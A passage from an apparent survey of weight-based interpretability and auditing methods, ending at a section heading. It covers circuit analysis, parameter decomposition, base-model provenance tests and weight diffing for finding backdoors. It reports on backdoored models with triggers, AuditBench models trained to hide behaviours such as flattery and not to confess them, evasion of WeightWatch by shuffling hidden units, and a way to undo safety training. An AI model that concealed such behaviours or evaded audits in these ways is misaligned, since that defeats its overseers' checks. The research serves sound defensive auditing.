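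For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream with two dimensions. The embeddings are vectors of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart: cat is (1, 0), dog is (−0.5, 0.87) and fish is (−0.5, −0.87). The unembedding takes the dot product of the residual stream with each of these same vectors. In one head, W_O W_V doubles every vector, so attending to cat writes (2, 0), which adds 2 to the logit for cat and subtracts 1 from the logits for dog and fish. In a second head, W_O W_V doubles every vector and rotates it by 120 degrees.

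| Token attended to | First head's effect on cat, dog, fish | Second head's effect on cat, dog, fish |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 2, −1, −1 | −1, 2, −1 |
| dog | −1, 2, −1 | −1, −1, 2 |
| fish | −1, −1, 2 | 2, −1, −1 |

The positive diagonal shows that the first head is a copying head, which makes a token more likely to appear again. The second head promotes a different token instead. Both versions of W_O W_V have singular values 2 and 2, so no measure based on singular values alone could distinguish the two heads.

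A real vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens, which gives each table 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need a summary. Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues. An eigenvector of an OV table is a mix of tokens whose effect on the scores is a multiple of the same mix, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that the mix raises its own score. The copying head above has eigenvalues of 3, 3 and 0, while the second head has no positive ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with reading the largest table entries. (A general-purpose language model has also rediscovered copying heads from raw weights, as a later section describes.)

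The test can mislead for individual tokens. A table with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

The tables can also predict mistakes. If a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and promotes "mind", and attends from "at" back to "keep" and promotes "bay", it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the OV table depends only on the earlier token and can't adjust the output to the current one. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables of one-layer models. The same matrix products are a starting point for proofs about a model's behaviour across all inputs.

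### Finding an induction head

A single head that attends to earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what it finds can only predict that token again. To continue a repeated phrase, a model must predict the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models do this with a pair of heads, and that the pairing can be seen in the weights.

The first-layer head attends to the previous position and writes that token into spare directions of the residual stream, so every position also carries the token before it. The second-layer head, called an induction head, uses the spare directions for its keys. Marking the first head's matrices with a prime, the table that governs the second head's attention is

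W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W′_O W′_V W_E

Suppose this table has 4 on its diagonal and −2 elsewhere, and the model has just read "cat dog fish cat". The current token is the second "cat".

| Position | Token | Token before it | Attention score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | none | 0 | 1.8% |
| 2 | dog | cat | 4 | 97.7% |
| 3 | fish | dog | −2 | 0.2% |
| 4 | cat | fish | −2 | 0.2% |

Nearly all the attention goes to "dog". If the second head's OV table also has a positive diagonal, the head raises the score of "dog" as the next token. The two positive diagonals, together with a first head that attends one position back, establish this behaviour without a forward pass on this or any other sequence.

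To search for such pairs, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of one head's output a later head uses in its keys. They multiplied W_QᵀW_K of the later head by W_O W_V of the earlier one, took the Frobenius norm of the product and divided it by the norms of the two factors. The result is zero if the earlier head writes only to directions that don't affect the later head's keys. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. In a two-layer model, the strongest connections ran from one previous-token head to several second-layer heads, all of which had strongly positive eigenvalues in both of the tables that an induction head needs.

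The researchers confirmed the reading by running the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy. A bug in the team's matrix software had hidden some connections, and figures corrected after publication showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic description of the mechanism was right, but the circuit in the model was larger than the minimal one derived by hand.

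### Translating weights into tokens

In a deep model, a head in the middle layers receives vectors that earlier layers have changed, so multiplying by the embedding matrix does not give its exact input. Researchers still use this method because they assume that a direction keeps roughly the same meaning throughout the residual stream, since all layers add to the same running total.

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to every weight matrix in a transformer, mostly using GPT-2 medium. Each hidden unit in an MLP has a vector of outgoing weights, and the dot product of that vector with each token's direction gives a score for that token. In the three-token example, an outgoing vector of (−1, 0) scores −1 for cat and 0.5 for dog and fish, so the unit promotes dog and fish and suppresses cat. The same calculation on the unit's incoming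 weights identifies tokens that switch it on.

Rewriting a matrix in terms of tokens without losing information requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. Dar and colleagues used the transpose instead, because people can read only the few highest of the 50,000 scores, and with the standard inverse those few represent the original vector poorly.

Two tests showed that the translation preserved some meaning. In the first, they moved the weights of a fine-tuned film-review classifier, via the vocabulary, into a different model that had received only general training. Without further training, the combined model classified reviews with 70% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but in only 30% of cases. In the second, they compared two BERT language models trained from different random starting points and found that layers at the same depth matched each other once translated into tokens.

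Millidge and Black (2022), in *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*, split the matrices first, then translated the singular vectors into lists of tokens and had a language model interpret the lists. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, object that such lists don't pair inputs with outputs. A head whose top outputs are Paris, Cairo and Rome might turn countries into their capitals or just copy the names of capitals.

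Elhelo and Geva's own method, MAPS, keeps the pairs. It computes the OV table of every head and compares it with lists of token pairs that express a relation, such as France and Paris. A head's score for the relation is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the k tokens the head promotes most when given the first. For most relations, k is 10 (25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. A random ordering of 50,000 tokens would put a given token in the top 10 only 0.02% of the time.

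They applied MAPS to 20 relations in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B, and checked the results by running the models. First they compared the scores with the heads' outputs on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals but only 0.36 for words and their last letters, because a head's behaviour can depend on the surrounding text. Then they switched off the heads that MAPS had identified. The table shows Pythia 12B's accuracy for three relations.

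| Relation | All heads on | MAPS heads off | Same number of random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |

Accuracy on unrelated tasks barely changed when Elhelo and Geva removed the country-to-capital heads, but it fell noticeably for some other relations. Removing the heads for comparatives such as "faster" cut accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%. The tests could remove up to 150 heads at once, so they show that the identified set matters but don't confirm the label on each head. In GPT-2 small and medium, Elhelo and Geva recovered all the heads that earlier researchers had identified for copying names or recalling capitals, and found 71 more with similar operations.

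To find relations outside a fixed list, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose vectors each head enlarges most. For each token, they listed the five tokens that the head maps it to most strongly, then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in the head's mappings. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the first and last layers. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present in 80% of the cases they checked.

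The 62% of heads may be only partly understood, since thirty tokens are less than 0.1% of the vocabulary and heads often do several unrelated things. MAPS also leaves out the QK circuit, so it describes what a head would output for a token but not when the head attends to that token. It can't capture idioms, positions or anything else that doesn't fit into a pair of tokens.

### Where products fail

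MLPs are the largest obstacle, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Multiplying straight through the hand-computed network as if its ReLUs were absent gives

y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂

This is correct when one or both inputs are on, but it gives 2 instead of 0 when both are off. It also suggests that turning on an input always lowers the output, when turning on the first input raises it. An auditor can still multiply the matrices before the ReLU to find which tokens activate a hidden unit, and multiply those after it to find which tokens the unit promotes, but can't multiply through the ReLU itself. Because many attention heads depend on MLPs, Elhage and colleagues think that attention analysis alone can explain less than the third of the parameters outside the MLPs.

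Normalisation is a subtler problem. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer, so the effect of any one contribution depends on everything else in the stream. Dar and colleagues leave this out of their analysis because rescaling changes a vector's length but not its direction. Ignoring length is reasonable for ranking tokens, but attention shares depend on it. If other contributions make the stream three times as long in the induction example, normalisation divides both the query and the key by three, and the scores of 4 and −2 become 0.44 and −0.22. The share of attention on "dog" then drops from 98% to 37% with the same weights.

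Shared directions also create connections that never matter. In the earlier superposition example, the false readings between neighbouring features appear in a matrix product as real connections, although the bias cancels them whenever only one feature is active. Whether a connection matters depends on which features occur together, and the product doesn't contain that information.

### Networks built to be easier to read

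One response is to change the architecture so that the weight products stay exact. In a bilinear MLP, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The layer's output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and an auditor can calculate every coefficient from the weights.

A single bilinear unit can compute the same function as the whole hand-computed network, because (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂) is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Its coefficients form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The matrix has an eigenvalue of 2 for the direction (1, −1) and 0 for (1, 1), so the unit's output depends only on the difference between the inputs. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of eigendecomposition to image classifiers and small language models. They found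 that a few eigenvectors often accounted for most of a layer's behaviour, and they used the weights to design images that fooled a classifier.

The decomposition is exact for one layer. Stacking two layers produces products of four inputs, and three layers produce products of eight, so the number of coefficients soon becomes unmanageable. Attention and normalisation also remain nonlinear.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers kept the usual nonlinearities but forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so each hidden unit had only a few connections to trace. For simple tasks, they could then prune the model to a small circuit whose parts had recognisable roles. The pruning used examples of each task, so the circuits did not come from the weights alone. Sparser models were easier to understand but less capable, and the researchers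 struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Both approaches depend on a decision that the developer makes before training. They offer little to someone auditing an ordinary model that already exists.

### Splitting an existing network into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is meant to separate the weights of an ordinary network into the mechanisms it uses. The SVD can't do this when features share dimensions, because it never produces more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. For example, it splits a matrix that stores five features in two dimensions into two pieces instead of the natural five.

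Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for a better division. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a set of candidate components, each as large as the whole network, and improves them in repeated steps:

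1. Run the original network on a batch of training inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the outputs.
2. Keep only the components with the largest contributions, up to a preset number k, and run the network again with just those.
3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses: the gap between their sum and the original weights, the gap between the outputs of the two runs, and a penalty on the singular values of the active components, which favours simple matrices.

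Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. In the network with five features in two dimensions, each feature should have a component containing only its own column of weights. APD found all five components. Their average cosine similarity to the true columns was 0.998 (1 means the same direction), but they were about 11% too short. A harder network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units, and APD found a component for each function. When they spread the 50 units over two layers, more of the components mixed two functions.

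Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a short summary of the work, acknowledges that the results needed a lot of tuning and suggests that the preset k may have caused the mixing. The right k depends on how many mechanisms an input uses, which the method is supposed to discover. Storing many components, each the size of the full network, is also impractical for large networks.

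*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both problems. SPD splits each weight matrix into pieces that each have one input direction and one output direction, and it allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Small auxiliary networks estimate each piece's causal importance on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so less important pieces can shrink more, and checks whether the output stays the same.

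SPD shrinks the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts because removing them all together can hide a mistake. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one alone changes the output by 5. SPD would learn to rate both as important. Its four losses penalise a gap between the pieces and the original weights, changes in the output when all layers are randomly shrunk at once, changes in the output when one layer is randomly shrunk at a time, and high importance ratings.

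On the network with five features, SPD recovered the directions almost perfectly and the lengths to within 1%. It also handled a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 hidden units, whereas APD had struggled beyond two layers. On the earlier network with 100 functions and 50 hidden units, APD had divided the matrix of outgoing weights into about 100 components, but SPD treated it as one mechanism that is always in use. Even for a network this small, the correct answer was partly a matter of judgement. Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure beforehand which result was right and now think that APD was wrong.

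The newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Instead of relying only on random shrinking, it also searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most. It has five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging removals that the search finds |
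| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals |
| Importance minimality | High importance ratings on each input |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many inputs, which may combine separate mechanisms |
| Remainder size | Weights that the pieces leave unaccounted for |

Researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the first full language model decomposed in this way. They split all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were important at any one position in a text. Giving VPD up to four times as many pieces barely changed the number it used, which suggests that the count reflects the model more than VPD's settings.

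Many pieces have recognisable roles. One piece in a key matrix responds to the word "it", and another to punctuation, spaces and line breaks. In this model, several heads share the role of a previous-token head. One query piece and one key piece, both spread over those heads, produce most of the attention to recent tokens, and removing the query piece sharply reduces that attention. An auditor who treated each head as a separate unit would therefore have divided one mechanism into several. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing a single piece.

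The pieces reconstruct the original model less well than the neat examples suggest. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71, and with all the pieces it is 2.72. Keeping only the important pieces raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about 8–12% of its training. If the search for damaging removals runs long enough, it also finds combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changes the output. The change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (0 means identical), was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard perfect robustness as the goal, since a search can exploit faint interference between unused mechanisms, but they say it is unclear how much robustness is enough.

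Parameter decomposition splits a network's parameters, but it needs data to do so. All three versions run the network on training inputs thousands of times to learn which pieces matter, so they belong in the real-traffic grade of audit. This seriously limits their use for finding backdoors, because if the trigger never appears in the data, the weights behind it are never important and little in the method separates them into their own piece. Scale is the other limitation, since the largest model MAPS has covered is about a thousand times the size of the one VPD has split. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the weight difference left by fine-tuning instead of to a whole model.

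## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Most of what a fine-tuned model contains comes from its base model. Subtracting the base's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed, which is usually much easier to study. But if an auditor subtracts a model of the same shape that isn't the actual base, the result mixes two unrelated sets of weights, and its strongest components have little to do with the fine-tuning.

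### Confirming the base

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no information about their parent model. Their method, MoTHer, reconstructs the family tree of a set of models from their weights alone. It computes the distance between each pair of corresponding weight matrices (the square root of the sum of squared differences) and averages it over layers. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a 0.99 correlation with the number of links between two models in the tree. For LoRA fine-tunes, MoTHer instead counts the nonzero singular values of the difference between the matrices, because an adapter of rank *r* produces at most *r* of them.

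The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it doesn't reveal which came first. MoTHer infers the order from kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outlying weights are, calculated as the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. For example, the weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while a −2, six zeros and a 2 have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4. Horwitz and colleagues observed that kurtosis rises during broad pre-training and falls during fine-tuning on a narrow task, so the auditor has to know which kind of training took place. If two fine-tuned models are parent and child, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

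MoTHer was tested on four collections of 105 image models, with the models in each collection descended from five unrelated bases. A link counted as correct only if MoTHer got both the parent and the direction right.

| Fine-tuning in the collection | Links correct |
|---|---|
| LoRA with varying ranks | 100% |
| LoRA with one fixed rank | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| A mixture of LoRA and full | 83% |

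MoTHer sorted the models into their five families without error, although it was given the number of families in advance. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, placing version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. It doesn't yet handle merged models, which have two parents.

An auditor who only needs to check a claimed base can use a test with a known error rate. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate a p-value, the chance that two unrelated models would look at least this similar. The test makes use of a weight symmetry. The random weights at the start of training have no preferred order of hidden units, so unit 1 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 1 in an unrelated model. Fine-tuning leaves the units in their places. The test has four steps:

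1. Compare the incoming weights of every hidden unit in one model with those of every unit in the other, using cosine similarity.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, and convert the result to a p-value.
4. Repeat for each layer and combine the p-values.

If two unrelated models each had a layer of ten hidden units, all ten units would match their counterparts in the same positions by chance about once in 3.6 million cases. Real layers have thousands of units, which makes a chance match far less likely.

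Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs from 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-2 7B and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

Because the p-values are exact, the auditor can choose the false positive rate. With a threshold of 0.001, the test wrongly links one unrelated pair in a thousand. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights and comparing them at four points in training with four versions of the test. One of the 16 p-values was 0.027 and the rest were above 0.05, about what chance would produce.

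A low p-value shows that two models are related, but not that one was fine-tuned from the other, since two fine-tunes of the same base also share their starting weights. A model trained from scratch to imitate another's outputs counts as unrelated to it, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's would be pointless.

Anyone can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a second version for MLPs in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, as in most current language models. Shuffling these units leaves the model's output unchanged only if both sums move together. The test matches the two models' hidden units twice, once using each sum, and checks whether the matches agree. It requires running both models on text, and its p-values are no longer exact. Even so, the p-values were near zero for every related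 pair and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs. The test still detected a fine-tune of Llama 2 after they replaced any one of its 32 MLPs with a newly trained copy.

### Traces of the training data

The weight difference also contains some information about the fine-tuning data. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, trained more than 2,000 LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion and found that smaller datasets left larger weight differences. They suggest that a model overfits more quickly when trained on only a few images. Their method, DSiRe, compares the singular values of each layer with those of reference adapters trained on known numbers of images. It finds the closest match for each layer, then predicts the dataset size by a vote across layers.

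For adapters trained on one to six images, DSiRe predicted the exact number of training images 69% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and its average error was 0.36 images. When the possible dataset sizes were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 images, it was right 92% of the time. Predictions based on the overall size of the weight difference were almost as accurate, at 65% and 87%. DSiRe belongs in the model-zoo grade because the auditor needs reference adapters for the same base model.

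Finding out what the fine-tuning data contained is harder. Anyone with the base model can calculate how training on a given text would change its weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to search a large collection for texts whose combined effect would move the base model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned model. The method adds texts one at a time and takes account of those already chosen, because the texts that score best individually tend to be near-duplicates.

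In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to sort news stories into four categories, then tried to approximate its training data with 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. A new model trained on the selected passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real data. Accuracy was only 48% when they chose the passages that scored best individually. With a Llama model fine-tuned on web pages, the selected texts also closed most of the gap between random texts and the real data.

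The method finds texts that have a similar effect to the true data but don't necessarily resemble it. In the web-page test, the selection shared 85.0% of its vocabulary with the true data, compared with 85.1% for a random selection. The method also has to run the models to label the texts and calculate the pushes. It can't recover a secret trigger that appears nowhere in the collection.

### Decomposing the difference

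Suppose that subtracting the base from the fine-tuned model gives this weight difference for one matrix:

ΔW = [[0.6, 0.8], [0, 0]]

For the input (0.6, 0.8), the first output changes by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the second doesn't change. For the input (0.8, −0.6), the first output changes by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the fine-tuned and base matrices give the same output. The SVD of ΔW has one component, with a singular value of 1. Its right singular vector, (0.6, 0.8), is the input direction that produces the change, and its left singular vector, (1, 0), is the direction in which the output changes. For any input, the size of the change is the input's dot product with the right singular vector. The input (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 along (1, 0).

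Zhong and Raghunathan give an argument for why a backdoor might leave a piece like this. When a model trains on one example, the change to a matrix is a column of numbers (how the output should move) multiplied by a row of numbers (the input). If the matrix receives the same input at every step, the row stays the same, and the total change has only one piece however long training lasts. A trigger that appears in hundreds of training examples comes close to this because it repeatedly produces similar inputs. In real training, the inputs vary and the earlier layers change too, so the backdoor may leave more than one piece.

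### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix. It subtracts the base model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned model's and keeps the difference's 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer. This step requires no data, and the directions it produces have no labels.

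To monitor the running model, WeightWatch measures the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations at every token of ordinary conversations, and records the lowest and highest values. If a later prompt or reply produces a value outside this range, WeightWatch flags the text and widens the range to include the new value. The detection rates below apply to the first use of a trigger, since a repeat would fall inside the wider range.

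If a new conversation is like the previous n − 1, it has a 1/n chance of producing the highest value so far for a given direction and the same chance of producing the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, partly because one odd conversation can fall outside the previous range for several directions at once.

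Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine sets of language models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They set the normal ranges with a mix of real and synthetic conversations.

| Fine-tuning method | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
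| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Full | One word | 82% | 99% | 1.0% |
| Full | Two words together | 38% | 56% | 1.0% |
| Full | Either of two words | 47% | 73% | 1.0% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The figures for full fine-tuning are averages over saved versions of the models, and results varied widely between versions. With the two-word trigger, detection ranged from 8% to 100%. Some of those versions were saved before step 250 of training, around when the backdoor formed. Counting only the later ones raises the average to 72%, but the range is still 17% to 100%. An auditor with a single model can't tell where in that range it falls.

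Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak LoRA result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. Common words can't be the whole explanation, because when they repeated the experiment with invented words, the share flagged before the reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%.

On the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, WeightWatch did far better than BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs. With false positive rates of at most 2%, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in every model, while BEAT caught between 0% and 17%. The original tests of BEAT measured false positives on short, simple prompts, and the varied conversations in this test were much harder for it.

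WeightWatch can also detect prompts about topics that a developer has tried to make a model forget. Across three such models, it flagged 91% of replies about Harry Potter, 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security, and 95% of those about harmful content in general. Its false positive rates were below 2%.

Some of the directions also control the behaviour. In the model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, removing the flagged directions from the activations restored about three quarters of the lost accuracy on biology questions, although this required looser thresholds that flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. The same treatment worked less well on the Harry Potter model, which then named the series correctly but credited it to R. L. Stine. The technique can also undo safety training. Combined with a short prefix to the reply, it raised the success rate of harmful requests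 against the third model from under 10% to 82%.

### What the directions revealed in public models

To learn what a direction represents, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected the conversations with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to each direction, grouped them by topic and checked the topics with keyword searches.

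All three models had directions that responded to attempts to get around their safety training. Many of the conversations with extreme values along OLMo's directions, and to a lesser extent Qwen's, were about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Marketing was prominent in both OLMo and Llama, and solving equations was prominent in Llama. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could trace the Midjourney and marketing topics to ShareGPT, a collection of conversations in that data. Only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples mention Midjourney, so the method can detect topics that make up a small part of the training data.

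They also report that Qwen's directions respond to Chinese political ideology, but the evidence is thin. The Chinese word for "socialism" appeared in 15 of Qwen's extreme conversations, compared with 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's. A phrase for the Communist Party's Central Committee appeared in five of Qwen's, and in one each of OLMo's and Llama's.

If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the list may still include the backdoor's direction, but the conversations most extreme along that direction will be about something else.

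### Why the base matters

WeightWatch can also decompose the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, but the results are erratic. On the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, this version flagged 7%, 100%, 45%, 43% and 100% of triggered replies. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations, so on the first model it was no better than guessing.

The strongest output direction of a fine-tuned matrix can reflect the base model more than the fine-tuning. In the two-by-two example, the base matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 5), and the fine-tuned matrix has rows (2.6, 0.8) and (0, 5). The fine-tuned matrix's strongest output direction is about (0.21, 0.98), which is close to the base's strongest direction, (0, 1), and nearly at right angles to (1, 0), the direction that fine-tuning added.

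Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows about WeightWatch could evade it by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions. Subtracting the base model's weights would then compare the wrong entries. But the shuffle makes the weight difference suspiciously large, so the auditor would at least know something was wrong.

### Keeping only the strongest piece

Researchers can also use the decomposition to build a simplified model and question it. The test models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it, and the other half from chat transcripts that demonstrated it. Each model then learned not to confess through a second LoRA adapter, so its final weights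 differ from the base model's by the sum of the two adapters.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest piece of each matrix's weight difference and adds it to the base. The researchers hoped that this piece would hold the hidden behaviour and that the discarded pieces would hold the training against confessing it. They asked each simplified model 15 questions inviting it to confess, and GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85–98% of the models trained on documents, but for only 18–38% of those trained on transcripts.

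In one example, the planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The full model gave a general answer about hedging too much, while the simplified model's answer included the possibility that it was too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' trials, an investigating agent with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Their best tool, in which a helper model wrote varied text for the target to continue, reached 58% overall and 83–87% on the models trained on documents. Rank truncation improves on that, but the comparison isn't exact because their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than GPT-5.

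The idea that the strongest piece holds the behaviour is also unproven. Before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, and those trained on transcripts 10.5%. Rank truncation can at best remove the training against confession, so even if it separated the pieces perfectly, it would fail on a model that never learned to describe its own behaviour.

### Checking for a known trait

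Auditors looking for a known trait can construct a direction for it. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers that showed a trait, such as malice, and another copy on answers that showed the opposite. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's cancels much of what the two training runs had in common and leaves a direction for the trait. Adding this direction to a model's weights strengthened the trait, often in situations quite unlike the training examples.

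A developer can use the same direction to monitor a training run. The developer takes the weight difference between the current model and its starting point, treats it as one long list of numbers, and measures its cosine similarity with the trait's direction. If the trait's direction is (3, 4), a weight difference of (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and a difference of (4, −3) has a similarity of 0.

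The researchers tried this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. With a few exceptions, similarity to the "evil" direction distinguished these training runs from harmless ones, and nobody had to find a prompt on which the model misbehaved. The results are preliminary, and a single number of uncertain reliability gives a developer little to act on. The method also covers only traits that someone thought to train for, and it would miss bad behaviour that comes from a model's reasoning during use rather than from a disposition stored in its weights.

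### When the change is spread out

All of these methods work best when fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a few directions. The stable rank measures this concentration by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. It is 50/45, or about 1.1, for the matrix in the first section with singular values of √45 and √5, and 100 for a matrix with 100 equal singular values.

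In the second case, the top 20 pieces account for only 20% of the squared weights. The individual directions are also arbitrary, so an auditor would have little reason to study any one of them. When singular values are equal, many different sets of perpendicular directions give an equally valid SVD. When they are nearly equal, a little more training can change the directions completely.

In the AuditBench models that the researchers examined, most stable ranks were between 1 and 2, and models trained on transcripts tended to have higher stable ranks than those trained on documents. The researchers also tried rank truncation on a model with 52 small biases, such as writing "15.0 push-ups", and found much higher stable ranks. Keeping one piece per matrix revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three revealed three. The investigator had only ten guesses, so the most it could have found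 was ten.

Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in thousands of directions, whereas a LoRA adapter can change it in only as many directions as the adapter's rank. This may partly explain why WeightWatch did worse on fully fine-tuned models. No one has yet established whether rank truncation works on them.

The weaker pieces of the weight difference can matter even when the stronger ones look informative. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii) studied models that had learned shortcuts, misleading cues that go with the right answer in the training data. Across three language models and four classification tasks, deleting the weaker pieces reduced reliance on the shortcut while lowering accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The shortcut was mostly in the part of the difference that WeightWatch and rank truncation discard.

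### When harmless changes are mixed in

Most test models have one planted behaviour and little other fine-tuning. A commercial chat model learns thousands of harmless things during fine-tuning. If 25 of them leave stronger pieces in the weight difference than a backdoor does, a search of the 20 strongest pieces will miss the backdoor. An attacker could add strong, harmless changes to hide a backdoor in this way.

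The auditor can keep more directions, but by the bound above, doubling their number doubles the limit on false alarms unless the auditor also uses twice as many conversations to set the ranges. If the developer cooperates, a better option is to ask for the versions saved during training and subtract each from the next. A backdoor added at one stage then only has to stand out from the harmless changes made at that stage. Subtracting a trusted fine-tune trained on similar data can also remove some of the changes the two models share.

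Other methods learn from examples to recognise suspicious differences. These include detectors for poisoned LoRA adapters, covered in the next section, and the adapter in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025), which lets fine-tuned models describe their own changes.

### When the base is unpublished

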